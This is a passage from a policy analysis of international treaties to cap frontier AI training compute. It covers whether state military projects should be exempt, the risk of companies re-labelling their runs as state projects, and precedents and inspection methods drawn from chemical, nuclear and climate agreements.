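In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with figures from Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve science problems. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and add much of the capability later. Regulators also can't measure a model's perplexity before training starts, but they can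 calculate its planned FLOP. The two measures would work better together, with regulators using FLOP to decide which runs need permission and perplexity to tell when the FLOP limit has become too generous.

Neither measure limits what people do with finished models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. The British AI Security Institute's later warning about faster AI development suggests this has changed. A treaty written now would probably have to limit both training and the large-scale use of AI for AI research. The second limit could also apply to every owner.

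The draft's exceptions are the easiest part to stretch. Article IV(4) lets the technical body authorise runs for medical uses, driverless cars, safety tests and anything else its head, the Director-General, considers safe. Some of these runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP. The company could describe its 6 × 10^25 FLOP run as training for a medical assistant and argue that the assistant had to learn from general text to understand its patients. The finished model could probably also write software and plan cyberattacks.

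This brings back some of the problems of a purpose-based exemption, but with a better check, because the developer needs approval before it trains and the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. A rival government is a more sceptical judge than a government that wants the model for itself. The two could still agree to accept each other's doubtful projects, and the Director-General's general power is broad enough to include defence work. The draft also sets no upper limit on an authorised run. A fixed maximum would help, as would testing the finished model on tasks outside its stated field.

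### Existing rules that apply to every owner

The Chemical Weapons Convention already applies to every owner. Each Party's law must bind "any natural and legal person", meaning both people and organisations, according to *National implementing legislation*, a checklist for legislators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. The OPCW can inspect private chemical plants as well as government facilities. Neither a state that moved a weapons laboratory into a company nor a company that found a state sponsor would gain an exemption.

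This coverage depends on the national laws that enforce it. In a status report, OPCW (2024) counted 148 Parties, or 77%, with full penalties for offences involving chemical weapons. Only 130, or 67%, had fully extended their laws to conduct abroad. In the other Parties, the treaty may forbid an act that a national court can't punish. An AI treaty would have the same weakness, but could reduce it by requiring each Party to pass the necessary laws before its companies could buy more chips.

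The convention's rules also depend on why someone makes or keeps a toxic chemical, not only on the activity itself, because many such chemicals have lawful uses. A limit in FLOP applies whatever the purpose of the training run, although the exceptions in the Scher draft partly make purpose relevant again.

A UN Security Council demand on North Korea comes closer to an activity-based rule. In 2006 the Council told North Korea not to launch ballistic missiles. In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket that it said carried a satellite. After a North Korean nuclear test the following month, *Resolution 1874 (2009)* demanded that the country not conduct "any launch using ballistic missile technology". Satellite launchers and long-range missiles share much of their technology, so under this wording it no longer mattered whether North Korea called a launch civilian or which agency carried it out.

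The new wording settled the argument about labels but did not stop the launches. North Korea fired two more rockets in 2012, which it again called satellite launchers, and the Council condemned both launches. The resolution bound only North Korea, while the Council's permanent members continued to launch their own rockets. The resolution is a good model for drafting a rule, but it doesn't show that powerful states would accept such a rule for themselves.

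### How a single authorised laboratory brings the exemption back

Some proposals would let only one international body train advanced models. Hausenloy and colleagues call this body the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Member states would order cloud providers to block all other training runs above a suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the idea, with an "exclusive mandate" for MAGIC and a global cap on computing power for everyone else.

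MAGIC is appealing because researchers could study advanced AI without racing their competitors. But its exemption depends on who owns the training run. A company that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would break the law, while MAGIC could lawfully perform the same run on the same chips.

Drafters have precedents both for binding every Party equally and for exempting some. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The convention bans chemical weapons for every Party. The nuclear treaty lets five recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons while the other Parties promise not to acquire any. MAGIC's exemption resembles the one in the nuclear treaty, except that the exempt body would belong to all its members.

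An exemption for one international body is harder to abuse than one for any state project, because no government can grant the label alone. It would also be far more valuable, since its holder would have no lawful competitors. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss a more flexible version of MAGIC, with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Leading companies and national laboratories would compete to join the network. A company that succeeded might keep its building, staff and managers and change little except its name. Its host country would also have the chips and weights on its territory.

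Negotiators who wanted a joint laboratory could reduce this risk by having MAGIC employ its own staff at a single site. They could also exempt individual runs instead of the institution, so that MAGIC would have to apply for permission each time, give its reasons and submit to the same measurements as any other developer. If MAGIC lost control of its weights or its staff began working for one member's benefit, the Parties could refuse the next run.

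Even Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might lift its restrictions once certain conditions were met, and one possible condition is a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. A treaty could therefore start without an owner-based exemption and gain one years later.

### What may still depend on the owner

A treaty can treat all owners alike when deciding whether a limit applies and still treat them differently in other ways. It must also settle who is responsible for a breach and how inspectors check a run.

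| Question | Should the answer depend on the owner? | What a developer could still gain by re-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Does the limit apply to the run? | No | Nothing |
| Who answers for a breach? | Yes, because a state controls its ministries more directly than its companies | A state could deny that it permitted the run |
| How do inspectors check the run? | Sometimes, because some sites hold military secrets | A less intrusive inspection |

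Article IV forbids a Party to "conduct" a run above the limits or to "permit" one. If a ministry conducts the run, the state has clearly broken the agreement. If a company conducts it in secret, the state can say it knew nothing and had made reasonable efforts to prevent such runs. So a government would still have some reason to use a nominally private firm.

That reason is much weaker than under a state-only rule. In the earlier model, an exemption was worth $2 billion because it made a forbidden run lawful. Under the Scher draft, the run would be unlawful with either label, so switching labels would only give the state a better excuse. If the excuse were worth $0.1 billion and the switch still cost $0.2 billion, the state would never gain by switching. Drafters could make the excuse worth even less by holding a state responsible for every forbidden run in a facility it had declared, since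 its officials would have had access to the site.

Penalties for companies and ministries also have to differ. A state can fine a company or prosecute its directors, but a fine on its own defence ministry only moves public money from one account to another. Pressure over a ministry's breach has to come from other Parties. The draft lets the coalition's governing council call for sanctions or require a Party to give up AI hardware.

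Article VII(5) allows different inspection methods for different sites, depending on how likely each site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A military data centre might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. That could encourage a company to seek a defence contract so that its data centre counts as sensitive. Scher and colleagues recognise that other Parties might see unequal inspections as unfair, which is a different problem.

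The treaty could answer both concerns by basing the inspection method on the secrets at a site, not on who owns it, and by requiring every method to establish the same facts. Inspectors would need to know how many chips the site held, whether anyone had used them for training, and how much computation each run had taken. If the technical body can't get enough assurance, Article VII(3) requires the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they stay off, whether a company or a ministry owns them.

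## Whether states would accept limits on their own projects

A limit that applies to every owner leaves little to gain from re-labelling, but it binds only the states that join the treaty. If the United States refused to put its military projects under the limit, China would probably refuse too, and the treaty would not cover the projects that each side fears most. Negotiators may therefore prefer to exempt state projects, because a narrow treaty that the leading AI powers obey could prevent a larger number of dangerous training runs than a broad one they never sign.

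### Why a government might refuse

A government that lets foreign inspectors into a military data centre may reveal what its forces can do. It also gives up a possible advantage in return for a rival's promise, and may not learn in time that the rival has broken that promise.

Nuclear treaties give this argument some support. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews earlier treaties on weapons and the environment for lessons about limiting training runs. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons makes no exceptions and has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons, has 190 members.

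Finke also argues that states are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Governments will probably revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most subjects, so they will want to be able to leave. Finke assumes that no state can switch off another's chips, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. A state that signed and came to regret the limit might then stay in the treaty and cheat.

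An exemption for state projects would reduce that temptation, but Finke recommends a right to withdraw instead. A state could leave after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre. A right to withdraw carries much less risk of re-labelling than an exemption, because a state has to announce its withdrawal and the other Parties can prepare. Under an exemption, a state can adopt a company's project, stay in the treaty and report full compliance. However, the treaty would have to keep the limit in force during the notice period, because the 87-day run in the earlier example takes less than four months.

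States have accepted considerable intrusion when they were frightened enough. Finke attributes their consent to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at no less than one in three. It is unclear whether today's leaders fear AI that much.

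Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that past strategic arms treaties between two powers came about when the two were already equal or when one had decided that it could not win. Some American policymakers want to extend their country's lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty is close, but a weaker reason to exempt state projects, because the treaties he cites, such as SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited the two governments' own forces. Governments have accepted equal caps on their weapons more readily than a total ban.

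The United States and China have at least begun to discuss military use of AI. In September 2026 they agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A cap on training would require much more of both countries than these steps, which concern military use of AI.

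### When a narrow treaty covers more

Suppose that states with a share n of the world's computing power for frontier training would join a narrow treaty, and states with a share w would join a wide one. The narrow treaty covers only a fraction c of the computing power in its member states, because it exempts state projects. It covers more than the wide treaty if

n × c > w

The figures here are again hypothetical. If n is 90%, c is 90% and w is 30%, the narrow treaty covers 81% of the world's computing power and the wide one covers 30%. But in the earlier example of re-labelling, companies that obtained state status cut c from 90% to 20%, which would reduce the narrow treaty's coverage to 18%. With these values of n and w, the narrow treaty covers more than the wide one as long as c is above one third.

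The participation argument therefore depends on both how many states sign and how many companies can obtain the exemption. It is strongest if the exemption is hard to get and the United States and China would not sign the wide treaty. It fails if a contract or a transfer of title is enough to obtain the exemption.

The share of computing power a treaty covers also doesn't show whether it covers the most capable models or whether it will last. A wide treaty without the two leading powers might cover 30% of the world's chips but none of the most capable models. A narrow treaty could collapse if one power saw the other claim its own companies' projects as state projects to exempt them, and withdrew in response.

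### A plan for civilian AI alone

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for a treaty system that excludes military AI. States would found an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, just as aviation authorities check whether another country supervises its airlines properly. A certified state might license training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the companies that conduct them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions.

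Trager and colleagues put civilian AI first mainly because companies were building most of the leading models. They cite estimates that in 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also think that governments already know how to regulate an international industry, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. They still call regulation of military AI urgent, want states to pursue it in parallel, and expect civilian rules to test methods that might later apply to armed forces. It would be unfair to read their argument about what to do first as a defence of a permanent exemption.

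Their definition of civilian AI excludes only systems "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes". A project must meet both conditions to be exempt, so the exclusion is hard to obtain on paper. In the five-step path from customer to state project described earlier, a company would remain civilian even after selling its title to an agency and lending its engineers to a ministry, as long as its managers still chose what to train. It would clearly become exempt only when officials took over and commercial use ended.

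On the 2022 figures, a civilian-only system would have covered $47 billion, or 94%, of the combined American investment. If companies responsible for $30 billion of that had come under direct state authority, coverage would have dropped to 34%. Investment is only a rough proxy for training runs, and the figures are four years old, but the direction is clear. Such a treaty covers most of the field as long as companies remain outside state control, and loses coverage fastest if governments begin to take them over, which is also when an arms race would be most likely.

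Certification by jurisdiction creates another gap. A company could train a model under a ministry's authority and sell it afterwards, and its products would still come from a certified state. The organization could close this gap by certifying only states that keep exempt models off the market. It would also have to check how each state had applied the definition, since the government that classified a project as military might itself want the model.

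*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends that research institutions disclose military funding and commit to separating civilian from military staff, models, infrastructure and money. This might make it easier to check for re-labelling, because a company that followed the advice could not use the same engineers and weights for an exempt project and a public product. But armed forces increasingly rely on commercial cloud services and models, so full separation would be expensive for them.

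The same article points to a risk of the military label that a company's lawyers might overlook. Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to AI, but a company that declared its data centre a defence site could invite an attack on a building that also serves hospitals and banks.

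Other Parties would know little about how a government ran its exempt projects. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey of national AI rules because governments often do not publish rules in that field, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one.

### Submarine fuel and the nuclear inspectors

States wrote a military exemption into nuclear safeguards decades before any of them used it. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not forbid other military uses of the material, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement of 1972, therefore lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for such a use.

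The state must tell the IAEA what it intends and confirm that it will not make explosives from the material. The two then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA consents only to these arrangements, without approving the military activity or receiving classified information about it.

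No state had used the provision when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in 2021. Under AUKUS, Australia is to acquire submarines with reactors that run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. To reassure other states, Australia has said it will receive the reactors as sealed units and will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for them. China has objected that the IAEA has no adequate way to safeguard the material.

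Brazil is a harder case because it is developing its own submarine reactor and enriches uranium at home. Inspectors can follow a sealed foreign reactor from delivery to disposal more easily than fuel that passes through a country's own plants. Brazil's safeguards agreement, which also involves Argentina and a joint inspection agency, has a similar clause on naval propulsion. Iran, whose intentions many governments distrust, told the IAEA in 2018 that it also planned to build naval reactors.

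Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which lets states withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses such as submarine propulsion, is good evidence that a treaty can survive for a long time with an exemption in it. But few states wanted nuclear submarines or could build them, whereas a ministry could adopt a company's AI project within weeks. An AI treaty could usefully copy the requirements to declare quantities and to return to inspection when the military use ends. The second requirement would be harder to apply to AI, because uranium in a reactor can't be used for anything else, while a ministry can use a model and sell copies of it on the same day.

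### Emissions that armed forces did not have to count

Climate treaties are a less encouraging precedent. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol talks, the United States sought special treatment for its armed forces. The parties agreed that countries would exclude emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter from their national totals. Fuel for international flights and voyages, including military ones, also stayed outside the totals.

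The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, despite the exemption for armed forces. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would harm the American economy or that set no targets for developing countries, and the exemption addressed neither objection. Before negotiators offer a similar exemption in an AI treaty, they should find out whether it is what the reluctant government needs.

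The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no special rule for armed forces. In practice, governments decide how much of their military emissions to report separately, and many report little. Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated in 2022 that armed forces cause about 5.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, but the gaps in reporting make any such estimate uncertain. An exemption from a limit can thus leave other states without the data they would need to reconsider the exemption.

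Exemptions also do less damage to a climate treaty than to an AI treaty. Climate harm accumulates with emissions, so a treaty that misses 5% of emissions misses roughly 5% of the problem. If the danger from AI is that a single model escapes control, one exempt training run could cause all of the harm.

### Inspectors at chemical weapons sites

Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and so accepted a ban on its own chemical weapons and inspectors on its military bases. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles. The United States destroyed its last declared munitions at an army depot in Kentucky in July 2023.

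The convention protects unrelated secrets through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, which one Party can demand at any site in another, the host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of visiting all of them, and it may limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. If it withholds full access to an object, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object has nothing to do with a breach.

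An AI treaty could use much of this. Inspectors could count covered racks of chips without seeing what was on the screens, and an analysis could report only whether a run had exceeded the limit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's record has weaknesses, though. No member state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how effective managed access would be at a site that a government badly wanted to protect. American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Syria used chemical weapons after it had joined. And the great powers gave up weapons that their generals no longer thought essential, while many of today's generals expect AI to determine who wins wars. The convention shows that states will admit inspectors to military sites, but they gave up less than an AI treaty might require.

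### How inspectors could check a state's project

Two studies consider how to check AI projects that governments run or protect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheat is a state with billions of dollars to spend. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, allow for the party under inspection to be either a company or a government. Drawing on both, inspectors at a military data centre might proceed as follows:

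1. The government confidentially declares the site and the number of chips in it.
2. Inspectors count the chips, match their serial numbers, install cameras and watch the exits, so that nobody can move chips to a secret site.
3. If the ministry says it only runs finished models, technicians divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with connections between the groups that are too slow for a large training run.
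4. If the ministry says it is training a permitted model, inspectors rerun parts of the work in a separate data centre that both sides trust. It reports only whether the work matches the declaration.
5. Inspectors interview staff, and a protected channel lets employees report violations.

Slow connections are especially attractive for military sites because inspectors never need to see the ministry's code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit connection speeds with minor changes to existing equipment. But the limits might also block lawful work with images or video, and new training methods might work despite them.

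Rerunning work is more awkward because the trusted data centre would have to receive code and perhaps model weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Both sides would need to believe that nothing could leak from the data centre, and no facility exists for this purpose.

Inspectors would also have to account for nearly all of a site's computing time. The next table shows what fraction of a year a forbidden run would take on the 20,000 chips in the example.

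| Size of the forbidden run | Time on all 20,000 chips | Share of the site's year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours | 0.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 14.5 days | 4% |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 87 days | 24% |

A power meter accurate to within 2% could help reveal the largest of these runs but might miss the smallest. A lower cap therefore needs more intrusive or more precise monitoring than a higher one, so a government that objects to inspectors may find a higher cap easier to accept.

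Most of the advanced verification tools are not ready. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use attached devices that record either data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent all three until engineers make substantial progress. The other layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which governments could use much sooner. These may work less well against a state than against a company, because a military laboratory can select loyal staff and imprison those who talk.

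*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would begin with remote, cryptographic monitoring and later send auditors into data centres. An agreement made in the next year or two would probably have to reverse this order. Scher and Thiergart judge physical inspections feasible within a year, while the secure chips needed for remote monitoring would take at least two. Faster AI-assisted research may have shortened the time needed to develop the chips, but factories would still have to make them and technicians would have to install them.

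No verification method is much use at a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a secret one, the overall chance of detection would be about 30%. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so new ones are much easier to track than the millions already sold.

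States would still face scrutiny if they were exempt. Inspectors enforcing a cap need to know what a site's chips did, but to enforce an exemption they need the evidence of direction, funding and use described earlier, which a ministry may consider more sensitive than a count of its chips. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are not designed to verify ownership.

### Three compromises

Negotiators who can't agree on whether to exempt state projects fully or cover them fully have several options in between. They could apply one cap to everyone and inspect state sites confidentially. They could give each government a declared allowance above the cap, with a ceiling. Or they could let an international panel approve exceptions case by case.

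| Compromise | A company that seeks state status | A state that works through a company |
|---|---|---|
| One cap, with confidential inspection | Can't lawfully train a larger model | Can't lawfully train a larger model, but may deny that it knew of a breach |
| Capped state allowance | Can exceed the cap by using part of the allowance | Gains no larger run, because companies stay under the cap |
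| Exceptions case by case | Gains only if the panel favours state projects | Can have the company apply with a harmless civilian purpose |

If the same cap applies to states and companies, a state's remaining motive for using a company is deniability. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could require host governments and cloud providers to report violations. A government is likely to notice a huge training run on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so its silence would be evidence that it was involved, though not proof, since it might just have been incompetent.

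Under an annual allowance, a government that sponsors a company's run has less compute left for its own projects. Suppose each Party may use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year for state projects, enough for two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A ministry that adopts a company's run of that size loses half its allowance, so its own scientists have a reason to oppose the deal. Under an unlimited exemption, the ministry could adopt the run without reducing the compute available to them.

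This protection disappears if the ministry has no use for the allowance. With 100 Parties, the allowances would permit 200 such runs a year, and small states could sell most of them to foreign companies, so the treaty would have to forbid transfers and commercial use. It could also restrict allowances to states with large projects of their own, but the others might resent that, as many states resent the privileges of the five nuclear powers. The treaty should also limit the size of each run, or a government could use its whole allowance on one model twice as large. Every run within the allowance would still carry the risk that the cap was meant to prevent.

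Case-by-case approval handles that risk better, because the panel can refuse a run before it starts. It is also the hardest compromise for a defence ministry to accept. Under paragraph 14, a state tells the IAEA about a military use without asking for approval. With case-by-case approval, the ministry would have to explain to its rivals why it wanted a larger model, and it might prefer to hide the project. It could also have a company request the same run, claiming it was for medical research. To prevent this, the approval should forbid anyone, including the ministry, from using the weights for a purpose the panel had not approved. That condition would be hard to enforce once a ministry had a copy.

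A single cap with confidential inspection is the best of these options against re-labelling, and governments could start with chip counts, cameras and slow connections while engineers developed the rest. If the leading powers refused, an allowance would be a better concession than an open exemption, because other states would at least know its size. The allowance should have an end date. Finke proposes limiting training for five years while a new organization works out when to relax the limit. The allowance could expire at the same time, and a government that still wanted one would have to persuade the other Parties to renew it.
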